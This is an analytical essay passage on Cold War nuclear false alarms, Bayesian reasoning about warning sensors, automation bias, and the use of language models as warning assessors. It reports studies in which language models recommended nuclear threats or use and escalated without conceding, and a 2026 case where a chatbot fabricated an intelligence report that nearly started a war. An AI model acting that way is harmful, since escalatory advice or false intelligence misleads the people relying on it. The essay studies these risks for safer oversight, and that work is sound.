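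In June 1980, there were good reasons for doubt well before the alarms ended, because the numbers jumped, vanished and differed between command posts. Podvig's blog post *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) notes that nobody opened a conference on 28 May, apparently because officers took the six-second display for a random equipment failure. He sees no reasonable explanation for the threat assessment conference on 3 June. He also wonders why SAC sent its crews to their aircraft again on 6 June, when everybody knew that the system was producing false messages. The procedures were based on the assumption that a Soviet attack could come at any minute, and the checklists had no entry for an officer who didn't trust the display.

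Petrov gave several reasons for his 1983 decision, and his accounts differ. He told the Washington Post in 1999 that he had "a funny feeling in my gut" and that people don't start a war with only five missiles. Forden and colleagues also treat the number of missiles as decisive. Podvig adds that Petrov thought a surprise attack unlikely and knew false alarms happened. He was also in a good position to judge the system. Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) describes him as deputy head of the department of combat algorithms and says he spent most of his time fine-tuning Oko's software.

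In an interview for the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), Petrov said the strength of the alert made him suspicious. A target had to pass 28 or 29 checks, and he was not sure one could do so under the circumstances. The article does not give the small number of missiles as a reason for his doubt. Two years later he told TIME that he and his colleagues had built the system to rule out false alarms, which makes the system sound more trustworthy than his other accounts do.

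The lack of radar confirmation is the most doubtful of Petrov's reasons. The Los Angeles Times' *Russian who 'saved the world' recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015), an Associated Press story, reports that he trusted radar more than the satellites and that it could not confirm a launch. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* mentions the same reason. But the radars would also have detected nothing for roughly the first 15 minutes of a real attack. Unless Petrov waited much longer than his accounts suggest, he may have misremembered the later lack of radar detections as something he knew when he decided. The failed visual check does not have this problem. The BBC article's mention of "satellite radar operators" who had registered no missiles probably refers to that check too.

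The accounts even differ on what Petrov did. Forden and colleagues write that he took no action, while the BBC and the Associated Press say, as Podvig does, that he reported a malfunction or false information to his superiors. Petrov gave these interviews 16 to 32 years after the event, and journalists chose what to print, so the differences don't show that he invented anything.

He told the BBC that his colleagues, who were all professional soldiers, would have raised the alarm. An incident from the mid-1970s, described by Podvig, gives some reason to doubt this. A malfunction sent about thirty command centres of the Soviet missile forces an order to go on combat alert. Only one obeyed, and the others recognised the order as a mistake. An alert order is less frightening than a report of incoming missiles, but the incident shows that scepticism was not limited to officers with a civilian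 education.

There is much less evidence of how the Russians reasoned in 1995. The main evidence is an officer's remark to *Izvestia* about the rocket's harmless path and the report that leaders followed the rocket for about ten minutes. Given Podvig's doubts about how far the alarm went, the story that leaders waited calmly may be partly legend.

### Four kinds of grounds

| Alarm | Purpose of an attack | Reliability of the instrument | Independent confirmation | Value of waiting |
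|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 1979 | No argument on record | No argument on record | Satellites and radars showed no launches | Brzezinski waited for another call, if the story belongs to this date |
| June 1980 | No argument on record | Counts jumped, vanished and differed between posts | Direct sensor displays were empty, and NORAD denied an attack | Bomber crews started their engines but stayed on the ground |
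| September 1983 | Five missiles were too few | The system was new and the alert suspiciously strong | The visual check found no missile | Not among Petrov's reasons |
| January 1995 | One rocket was flying away from Russia | No argument on record | Satellites probably showed no American ICBMs | Leaders reportedly followed the rocket |

"No argument on record" means only that the accounts discussed so far contain none. An American officer may well have thought in November 1979 that a surprise attack made no sense.

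Unlike the other grounds, waiting gives no reason to think an alarm is false. It is worthwhile if better evidence is coming and the delay does little harm. Starting the bombers' engines in June 1980 made delay less dangerous, since the crews could have taken off quickly if the warning had proved true.

Waiting was also part of Soviet procedure. Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired Russian general and nuclear expert, told the Associated Press that the leadership would have waited for the radars whatever Petrov reported.

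### Five missiles in Bayes' terms

Petrov told the Associated Press that he was "only 50/50" when he had to decide. If that describes his belief before he considered the number of missiles, the odds form of Bayes' theorem shows how much that number should have changed it.

Suppose that half of all false alarms from the satellites would show ten missiles or fewer. How much such a small count lowers the odds of an attack then depends on how often an American attack would open with so few missiles. If 1 percent of attacks would, a small count is 50 times as likely in a false alarm as in an attack, and seeing one divides the odds of an attack by 50.

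| Share of attacks that open with a small count | How much likelier a small count is in a false alarm | Chance of attack, starting from even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 times | 2% |
| 5% | 10 times | 9% |
| 20% | 2.5 times | 29% |
| 50% | Equally likely | 50% |

If the United States would almost never open a war with a few missiles, Petrov's argument reduces an even chance of a real attack to 2%. If a small opening strike is plausible, the chance is still 29%, far too high to dismiss. The two results differ only because of what Petrov believed about American plans, which the satellite could not measure.

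The starting point of 50/50 is uncertain too. Petrov may have meant that these were his odds after taking the five missiles into account, in which case the calculation counts them twice. Removing the factor of 50 would then imply that he was 98% sure of an attack before he considered the number of missiles, which is hard to reconcile with his distrust of the system. He probably meant that he felt torn. A 50% chance is also much higher than the earlier base-rate calculation would justify, even for a tense year.

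A low missile count becomes stronger evidence of a false alarm as time passes, because even a massive attack begins with a first missile. Petrov recalled that the second siren came a minute after the first. If launches in a real attack occurred at random moments, at an average rate of 20 a minute, the satellite should have reported about 80 after four minutes, and a count of five or fewer would be practically impossible. At two launches a minute, it should have reported about eight, and a count of five or fewer would occur in 19% of attacks. A program could do this calculation, but someone would have to give it the enemy's expected launch rate.

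There were reasons to think a small strike was possible. According to the National Security Archive, the Soviet Union developed Perimeter, a semi-automatic system for ordering retaliation, largely because it feared a strike on its political leadership and central control systems. A first strike on a few command posts might not need hundreds of missiles. Podvig thinks Soviet officers could dismiss alarms partly because they expected a nuclear war to follow a long period of tension. During such a period, that expectation would make an alarm more believable.

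Petrov's argument that nobody would start a war with only five missiles also leaves out an accidental or unauthorised launch. In that case, the satellite would have correctly detected missiles even though the United States had not decided to attack. Podvig writes that Soviet leaders might not have retaliated against a single launch, or even a single explosion, because they would presumably have considered it an accident. A classifier limited to "attack" and "no attack" has no suitable label for such a launch.

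### The same argument in the other alarms

In November 1979, Petrov's argument would have supported the wrong conclusion, because the simulated attack had the size and pattern that planners expected of a real one. If half of all attacks but only 5% of false alarms would show more than 1,000 missiles, a display of 1,400 would multiply the odds of an attack by ten, which would raise a 50% probability to 91%. Brzezinski's reaction fits this reasoning, since his aide told him that 2,200 missiles meant an all-out attack.

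On 3 June 1980, judging the warning by the number of missiles would have suggested a false alarm at first, because SAC's count of two was too few for an attack. Within minutes the count rose to 2,020, and the same reasoning would have suggested a real attack. In 1995 a single rocket was again too few, unless it was the kind of strike Russian officers had studied, meant to blind their warning system.

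The number of missiles in a false alarm depends on the fault. Clouds produced five, and a test scenario produced more than a thousand. A rule that dismisses small counts would therefore catch only some false alarms. It would also be dangerous against a country that has only a few long-range missiles, or one that had learned of the rule.

### What a designer could write into a fusion classifier

Checking for independent confirmation is the easiest part of the doubters' reasoning to program. For each reported launch, the program can calculate which other sensors should have detected the missile by then and check whether they reported it. This requires each sensor's position, coverage and error rate, which engineers can measure or calculate.

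A program can also show what waiting would achieve. A classifier only gives a probability for the present moment, but the same software could display when the next useful evidence is due. The following figures add a radar to Petrov's case. It detects 99% of attacks and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false report, and its errors are independent of the satellite's.

| Situation | Small strike very unlikely (factor of 50) | Small strike plausible (factor of 2.5) |
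|---|---|---|
| Five missiles reported, radar still below the horizon | 2% | 29% |
| Radar should see missiles but reports none | 0.02% | 0.4% |
| Radar reports missiles | 99.5% | 99.97% |

Two officers with different views of American strategy disagree widely until the radar can contribute, then practically agree, whatever it shows. Waiting about 15 minutes would therefore have made the uncertain belief about the enemy almost irrelevant. Whether a government can wait that long depends on its strategy and the survival of its forces, and adjusting the classifier cannot make the delay possible.

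Engineers can partly program a machine to account for an instrument's reliability. They can write rules against impossible data, such as missiles that vanish in flight, and enter a rate for known faults. But a new system's record is too short to estimate that rate well. In September 1983, Oko had been in service for nine months. Even with no serious false alarms in that time, its true rate could have been as high as four a year, at 95% confidence. Its actual record was worse, since operators knew of earlier false alarms.

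Petrov's suspicion of an alert that was too strong can also become a rule. If a real launch passed each of 28 independent checks 95% of the time, it would pass all of them only 24% of the time, while a bright reflection might pass them all because of a single shared property. In the earlier brightness example, too, the reflection received a higher confidence than a real missile. A designer could compare each result with the usual results for real launches and mark those that look too good. (Many genuine launches might look unusually clean as well, so the mark should prompt a check and not a rejection.)

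Of the doubters' reasons, the one about an attack's purpose is the hardest to program honestly. Engineers build assumptions about the enemy's plans into a fusion classifier when they choose which attacks to simulate, as with the blinding strikes of 1995, and officers cannot see those choices. It would be safer to leave the enemy's plans out of the classifier and apply them in a separate, visible calculation, as in the table of small strikes. Officers could then see how much the answer changes as the assumed figure goes from 1% to 20%, and debate the assumption directly.

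### The four alarms and the language-model assessor

The language-model assessor could in principle use every kind of reason for doubt, because people have written about all of them. It would have had to rely on an opinion about the enemy more in some alarms than in others.

| Alarm | What the assessor would have had to do | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| November 1979 | Give the empty sensor displays more weight than a convincing attack picture | Probably rejected |
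| June 1980 | Notice the empty displays and the impossible sequence of counts | Probably rejected |
| September 1983 | Estimate how reliable a new system is and how likely a small strike is | Uncertain |
| January 1995 | Match the launch notice to the radar track | Probably rejected with the notice, uncertain without it |

In the two American cases, an assessor told to list every sensor that should have detected the missiles, and what each one showed, would probably have found the contradiction without needing a view on Soviet intentions. In November 1979, such a view might even have done harm, because the display looked so much like an expected attack.

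In September 1983, the sensor evidence was weaker and the background more alarming. Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner that month, and NATO was preparing an exercise called Able Archer that simulated nuclear war. Reports about such events should raise the estimated chance of an attack somewhat, but they are not evidence of whether a satellite has mistaken a cloud for a missile. An assessor might still let frightening language in those reports influence how it judged the satellite's warning.

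A model trained on no text about Petrov could still have produced his main argument, because strategists had long written that a first strike makes sense only if it destroys most of the enemy's missiles. Its training text would also have covered strikes on leaders and command posts. Experiments would be needed to find out which of these the model gave more weight, and whether it did so consistently.

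### What crisis simulations have measured

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, ran the largest experiment discussed here. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 on escalation in a crisis and 25 each on arms control, acquiring nuclear weapons, and stopping others from acquiring them. The researchers turned these into 9,514 prompts by inserting different countries and adding sentences that made the situation sound more threatening. Eight language models from American and Chinese developers answered each prompt five times, with the options in random order, giving about 380,000 answers.

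The escalation scenarios offered five options: no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, and using nuclear force. The two nuclear options together made up between 8% of answers, for Baidu's ERNIE, and 23%, for Zhipu's GLM. Almost all of these answers were threats. Nuclear use made up less than 2% of each model's answers and none of those from Anthropic's Claude.

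The models were inconsistent, giving the same answer in all five runs for only 43% of the escalation prompts, with a range from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Google's Gemini. For 24% of the prompts, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. If every prompt were equally uncertain, 43% agreement would mean that a model departed from its usual answer in roughly one run in six. A warning officer could ask an assessor five times and take the majority answer, but this would remove only the random part of the error. The model's misconceptions would affect all five runs on the same data, just as one cloud can affect five reports from the same satellite.

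The share of nuclear options depended more on which country the model advised than on the wording. Averaged over the models, it was 31% for North Korea and about 10% for the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this a bias, because countries have different nuclear policies and some threaten early use on purpose. Adding sentences about a threat to the country's existence and a possible strategic nuclear strike raised the share significantly for three of the eight models, by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and about four each for GPT and GLM. This somewhat supports the worry about alarming background reports, although the added sentences changed the described situation as well as its tone.

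Other simulations were less reassuring. Jensen and colleagues summarise a 2026 study by Payne in which language models led opposing states through a crisis over several turns. The norm against using nuclear weapons did not restrain the models. Threats led to escalation more often than they made the other side yield, and models under pressure reduced their violence but never made concessions or withdrew. In the benchmark, models almost never chose nuclear use. The format may explain part of the difference, because each side in Payne's simulation could react to the other's last threat, while models answer a single question in the benchmark. A 2026 study by Touchent found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than when they reasoned in English.

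None of these results shows whether a model can recognise a false alarm, because the models had to choose a response rather than judge whether a warning was true. In one of the benchmark's scenarios, for example, the model is told as fact that conventional strikes have destroyed half of a country's nuclear arsenal, and it has to recommend what to do next.

A cautious response can't show what probability a model assigns to an attack either. In the earlier comparison of striking and waiting, waiting was the right advice whenever the probability of attack was below 99.9%, so a model that answers "no escalation" might put that probability at 1% or 99%. Its output to officers could recommend restraint every time and still label every false alarm as real.

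The benchmark also omits the option to request more information, the response that mattered most in the four alarms, as Jensen and colleagues acknowledge. In a smaller run that added "None of the above", models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers and could describe an alternative. Across all four subjects, the alternatives mostly combined the listed options or attached conditions to them. The researchers stress that they have no correct answers or human answers for comparison. They present the results as tendencies of particular model versions, not as evidence that any model is fit for nuclear decisions.

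### Testing judgement instead of memory

A test of judgement needs scenarios in which the warning could be real or false. Petrov's case would mainly test memory, because current models have been trained on accounts of it. Removing the names may not be enough, because the combination of five reported missiles and sunlight on clouds is easy to recognise.

Every known alarm about a mass nuclear attack has been false, so a model trained on accounts of them may have learned that such alarms are always false. It would then pass any test made up of historical cases but also classify the alarm for a real attack as false.

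A fair test would use a new scenario that requires the same reasoning. For example, a coastal state's new radar network reports six cruise missiles heading for its capital. The system has raised false alarms before, a camera on the coast shows nothing, and any missiles would come within range of a second radar in four minutes. The model has to estimate the probability of an attack now and again after the second radar reports.

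Each scenario also needs a second version in which one relevant fact is different. For example, the opponent's plans could always call for hundreds of missiles in one version and include small strikes on command posts in the other. If the scenario gives the same probabilities as in Petrov's case, the right answers are 2% and 29%. A model that gives 3% both times has probably recognised a familiar kind of story without using the information about the opponent. Other versions could change only the names of the countries or the tone of the background reports, and the model's answer should then stay the same unless the names carry real information.

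Some of the scenarios have to end in a real attack. No historical records exist for these, but testers can decide at random whether an attack is under way and then generate sensor reports with known error rates. Bayes' theorem gives the correct probability of an attack in each case, so testers can score the model's estimates against it. The scores measure how well the model reasons from the stated assumptions, but they don't show whether those assumptions describe a real enemy.

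Testers can measure the effect of memory by including the famous cases undisguised. Suppose a model rejects 95 of 100 false alarms described with their real names and details, but only 60 of 100 equally difficult disguised ones. The 35-point gap comes from recognition, and only the lower figure is evidence of how the model would handle a new alarm. After each disguised scenario, testers could also ask the model which historical event that scenario resembles, and count the recognised ones separately.

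Jensen and colleagues already use some of these methods. Their experts took situations from the research literature and generalised them until they no longer described a particular historical case. The researchers then swapped the countries and repeated every question. They have also published the scenarios and the models' answers, so others can check the work. But future models may be trained on that material, so an agency testing a warning assessor would have to write new scenarios for each model and keep them secret until the test was over.

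## Whether operators would have doubted a machine they trusted

Every system in the replay is advisory, so its wrong answers do harm only if officers act on them. Petrov doubted the alarm partly because Oko, the Soviet warning system, was new and had raised false alarms before. Miller (2021) argues that Petrov might not have hesitated if Oko had been highly reliable. If so, a more reliable system could have been more dangerous when it did raise a false alarm.

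The moon echoes of 1960 fit Miller's argument. RTVI quotes Nathan Orlando's account, in which the Greenland radar reported a missile attack with a probability of 99.9%. The radar was new, and its crew still looked for another explanation. But Petrov's case supports her argument only in part. The failed visual check and the small number of missiles would have given him reasons for doubt even with a better system.

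It is also reasonable to trust a reliable system more. Suppose again that the chance of an attack is 1 in 1,000 per year and that the system detects every attack.

| Average time between false alarms | Chance that an alarm is real | Chance of seeing no false alarm in a 20-year career |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.1% | Practically zero |
| 10 years | 1% | 14% |
| 100 years | 9% | 82% |
| 1,000 years | 50% | 98% |

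If the system raised one false alarm per century, most officers would retire without seeing it fail, even though about ten in eleven of its alarms would be false. Their experience would lead them to trust it but couldn't show them how rare a real attack is.

### The lumberjack effect

Researchers who study automation call a related problem the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. The more capable the automation, the worse people perform when it fails. Miller describes the mechanism as a paradox in which operators pay less attention to a system, and question it less, as it becomes more reliable and useful. She expects the risk to be highest for software that recommends decisions about nuclear weapons, because its users could become careless after seeing it perform well in peacetime and war games.

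Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments in a 2014 analysis in *Human Factors*. As automation took over more of a task, people performed better and had less work while it functioned, but they performed worse when it failed. This drop in performance was most likely when the automation chose what to do as well as analysing information. By that standard, a warning display that recommends a response is riskier than one that only shows tracks. The fusion classifier is close to that boundary, because it reports an attack but does not choose the response.

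A 1993 experiment by Raja Parasuraman and colleagues tested how an automatic system's reliability affects whether people notice its failures. Participants steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while the system monitored the engine for faults. They caught about a third of the faults it missed when its reliability stayed constant, and about four fifths when its reliability alternated between high and low. Petrov knew of earlier false alarms, so he was closer to the people whose system varied in reliability.

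The effect may be weaker among professionals. In 2020 Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning reported not finding the expected trade-off among experienced nuclear power plant operators working in a realistic simulator. Missile warning crews resemble these operators more than they resemble students, although plant operators usually have more time in an emergency.

### Wrong advice beside correct instruments

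Automation bias can make people overlook something a machine did not report, or follow a machine when other evidence shows it is wrong. Linda Skitka and colleagues tested both errors in a 1999 experiment with 80 students in a simulated cockpit. Everyone had instruments that were always correct, and half also had a computer aid that was usually correct. When the aid failed to point out an event, its users responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without the aid. When the aid's recommendation conflicted with the instruments, its users followed it about 65% of the time.

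That second test resembles SAC's situation in June 1980, when a display was false but the sensor data were correct. Professional training does not remove the problem. In a 1998 study by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, airline pilots in a simulator received a false warning of an engine fire and shut the engine down, although the other engine instruments looked normal. Many later remembered supporting signs that had not been there.

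In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists with different levels of experience to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% of the time when it was wrong. Even among the most experienced, accuracy fell from about 82% to 46% when the suggestion was wrong.

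Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied this question with a national security task in a survey experiment published in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2024. They asked 9,000 adults from nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants gave an answer, received advice described as coming from a person or an algorithm, and could then change their answer. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust the algorithm. Automation bias appeared among those with a little knowledge and levelled off among those who knew most.

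This curve is a reason not to rely on a short introductory course alone to prepare a warning crew. But the participants were members of the public, not officers, and their mistakes had no serious consequences. Public and official reactions to automation can differ. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) reports survey experiments on nuclear threats backed by automatic launch systems. Members of the British public thought such threats more likely to cause accidental nuclear use than threats without automation, while members of Parliament showed no such difference. Those experiments were about launching weapons, so they don't show whether politicians would also be less suspicious of an automatic warning.

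### Confidence, explanations and training

A designer could try to prevent over-reliance by displaying the machine's confidence. Mark Steyvers and colleagues tested this with language models in a 2025 study in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. People overestimated how accurate the models' answers were, and longer explanations made people more confident even though the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording of the explanations to reflect the model's uncertainty, people became better at judging whether the answers were correct.

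For a warning system, that remedy works only to the extent that the machine's confidence is informative. In the earlier brightness example, a learned detector gave a cloud reflection a 99.998% chance of being a launch. An officer who matched his trust exactly to that number would have believed the false alarm more firmly than a real alarm.

Explanations have a similar weakness. Miller warns that explainable AI, which is meant to show users why a program reached its answer, could backfire by leading them to expect more reliability than the program has. Zana Buçinca and colleagues found some support for this worry in a 2021 experiment with 199 people. Participants relied less on wrong advice when the software made them think first, for instance by asking for their own answer, than when it only added an explanation. They also liked the software less when it did this, which could count against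 it if users have a say in what their organisation buys.

Training is the remaining remedy, but a 2025 trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues suggests it may not be enough. All 44 physicians in the trial had completed 20 hours of instruction in using AI. Half received correct advice from a language model on six cases, and the other half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six. The first group scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3%. The trial cannot show how much the course helped, because everyone had taken it, but the errors still lowered the scores of trained physicians. The physicians also had 75 minutes for the six cases, and the average of about 12 minutes per case was longer than the whole November 1979 conference.

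None of these experiments reproduces a warning centre. Officers work in crews, know their instruments and can call other command posts, all of which should help them. But they have less time than the people in the experiments, and they see far fewer failures. A good warning system might not fail once in an officer's career, whereas an experimenter has to make the machine fail often enough to measure the response in a short session. The experiments could therefore underestimate misplaced trust in a machine that has been reliable for years. They also can't reproduce the fear of starting a nuclear war, which would make officers more likely to doubt an alarm.

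### June 1980 and an AI display

The record of June 1980 is better evidence about warning officers than any laboratory result, but it does not show that they believed the display. SAC's officers could see that the satellites and the PAVE PAWS radars showed no launches, and they still sent the bomber crews to their aircraft. They resembled the students who followed the aid against their instruments, but they could have taken this step while doubting the display, because starting engines is a small precaution. If a missile count is 250 times as likely to come from a fault as from an attack, as in the earlier estimate, the precaution is still worthwhile if losing the bombers on the ground would be more than 250 times as bad as starting their engines for nothing.

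The alarm of 6 June is harder to defend in this way. In Podvig's reconstruction, the missile display conference ended four minutes after the first false numbers appeared, and NORAD had already formally denied an attack. SAC kept its alert going for another 13 minutes and did not end it until three minutes after the last false numbers had disappeared. By then everyone knew that the system was producing errors, so SAC seems to have kept acting on the display after people had stopped believing it.

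Podvig asks what would have happened if the screen had shown an assessment by a sophisticated AI program instead of a few digits. In 1980, SAC could call NORAD and ask whether the numbers were real. He writes that such a call might not settle the question if NORAD's staff did not know how the program had reached its assessment. He concludes that keeping a human in the loop guarantees little by itself, and that the design of the command network and the assumptions behind its procedures matter more than the technology.

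The case for his worry is strong, though lack of explanation is only part of the problem. NORAD's officers could not explain the false numbers in 1980 either, but they could reject "200 submarine-launched missiles" within minutes because the sensors contradicted it. An AI assessment such as "attack probable, 70%" may contain nothing that a single sensor can contradict, especially if the program has combined many weak signs. No one at NORAD could refute it unless the program also gave the estimated number of missiles in flight, where they had come from and which sensors should have detected them.

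### The Chinese ship in 2026

American officers eventually questioned an AI-assisted intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, reported for CNN that it circulated in the spring, during the war with Iran. Two of their sources said armed Americans were preparing to board the ship, and two said military aircraft were already in the air.

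Just before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report and found that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo. According to Lillis and Cohen, an analyst had asked it about intelligence on the ship's cargo list, and it had combined public information with secret intercepted communications. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, a format military officials trust. One source said the report was "entirely false" and had "almost started a war".

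The chatbot did roughly the same job as the language-model assessor, but its readers did not know the work was a chatbot's. The second use of AI removed the cue that might have prompted them to check. A test flag can get lost in the same way. An intelligence report needs a lasting label showing which statements came from a model and linking them to the original documents.

People found the error in time, but the case does not prove that human review works. They found it after the forces had begun to move, and CNN's account does not explain what made them look again. A ship also gives officials far more time than a missile does, so a check that came this late in a missile alarm could come after a leader had given an order.

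The evidence is still limited to CNN's four unnamed sources, and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* reports that Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons have asked for inspectors general to investigate, and notes that the material the senators released does not independently establish the failure. The senators want standards that keep every AI-generated error out of distributed intelligence. No organisation has managed that with human error, so showing where intelligence came from and checking it early seem more realistic.

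CNN's sources also said that young analysts, who grew up with these tools, are more likely to trust them uncritically. If the sources are right, familiarity with AI is a poor substitute for the deeper knowledge at the high end of Horowitz and Kahn's curve.

### The case for the trusted machine

People who favour machine learning in warning systems have a good answer to much of this. When the software rejects a false alarm, no tired officer has to judge it at night. Governments also shouldn't count on having an officer like Petrov on duty, since he himself thought his colleagues would have raised the alarm. Schwartz and Horowitz summarise the view that more accurate and timely warning could give leaders more time to consider a response. An article in War on the Rocks adds that warning systems exist as much to reassure leaders that no attack is under way as to alert them to one.

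Trust would help when a machine correctly rules out an attack. In November 1979, a fusion classifier on direct sensor feeds would probably have classified the event as "no attack", and command posts could have stood down sooner if they had believed it quickly. In June 1980, SAC gave too much weight to its display and too little to NORAD's denials.

Whether the gain outweighs the loss of doubt depends on how often the system raises a false alarm and how often officers believe one.

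| Average time between false alarms | Share of false alarms that officers believe | Average time between believed false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5% | 20 years |
| 10 years | 90% | 11 years |
| 50 years | 90% | 56 years |

Cutting false alarms tenfold increases the number that officers believe here, because they become eighteen times as likely to believe each one. A fiftyfold cut would reduce that number, however trusting officers became. If they used to believe 5% of false alarms, that share can rise at most twentyfold, to 100%, so any cut of more than twentyfold means they believe fewer.

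This is the best argument for the machine, and it holds even if the lumberjack effect is as strong as its researchers fear. But it requires a twentyfold reduction in serious false alarms. The Northrop Grumman filter's trial result amounts to only a fivefold reduction, and most of the false tracks it could have removed would probably never have alarmed anyone. If officers already dismissed 99 of 100 false alarms, the software would have to cut false alarms a hundredfold to guarantee an improvement. The calculation also leaves out attacks that a trusted machine wrongly dismisses.

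### Displays that keep doubt possible

Designers can have both a trusted machine and a doubting officer if the officer can form an opinion without the machine's help.

| Design | What it adds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor data beside the assessment | Evidence that can contradict the machine | Officers may give it too little weight |
| Officer judges before seeing the assessment | An independent second opinion | Delay |
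| Two officers, only one of whom sees the assessment | An independent second opinion without delay | Extra staff, and deference to rank |
| Practice with a failing machine | Experience of its errors | Simulated failures may leak into live warning |

SAC had the first arrangement in 1980, and it did not prevent two needless alerts. Officers also cannot interpret the output of 6,000 infrared detector elements directly, so a separate, simpler program has to turn it into a picture. If that program takes its data from the classifier's computer, both screens can show the same error. Crews would also need regular shifts without the classifier, or they would gradually lose the ability to judge the sensor picture on their own.

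Having officers judge before they see the machine's answer keeps their opinions independent. Suppose the machine wrongly reports an attack in 1% of difficult harmless cases, and an officer working alone does so in 10%. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.1% of cases. If the officer instead sees the machine's answer first and follows 65% of its wrong answers, as Skitka's students did, both are wrong in 0.65% of cases, more than six times as often, and the commander finds their agreement just as convincing.

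The delay need not be long. In November 1979, officers with direct sensor data found anomalies in less than a minute. The software could sound an alert at once and show its assessment a minute later. A minute is a small part of the 25 to 30 minutes of warning that satellites give, but it is between a seventh and a third of the three to seven minutes available after a submarine launch. Splitting the crew would suit a submarine launch better, provided that both officers recorded their judgements before comparing them. Otherwise, a junior officer might give way to a senior one who had seen the software's assessment.

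Miller argues that people and machines need to train together and learn from mistakes, and that this is difficult or impossible in early warning. In a 2008 experiment, Elin Bahner and colleagues trained people to use an automatic fault-finding aid and showed some of them that it could fail. Those people later checked its advice more thoroughly, though some still followed a wrong diagnosis. Warning crews could practise the same way on a copy of their system, but feeding false attacks into the live system would recreate the danger of November 1979. Officers who know they are in an exercise will also expect the machine to fail, which they won't on an ordinary shift.

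Procedures can make doubt easier to act on. The checklists of 1980 lacked an entry that could let any duty officer declare the AI assessment unreliable without first explaining the fault. With such an entry, command posts would take the assessment off the screen and compare the sensors one by one. They could still take reversible precautions, such as starting engines. During the alarm, only a commander with confirmation from a working sensor could put the assessment back into use.
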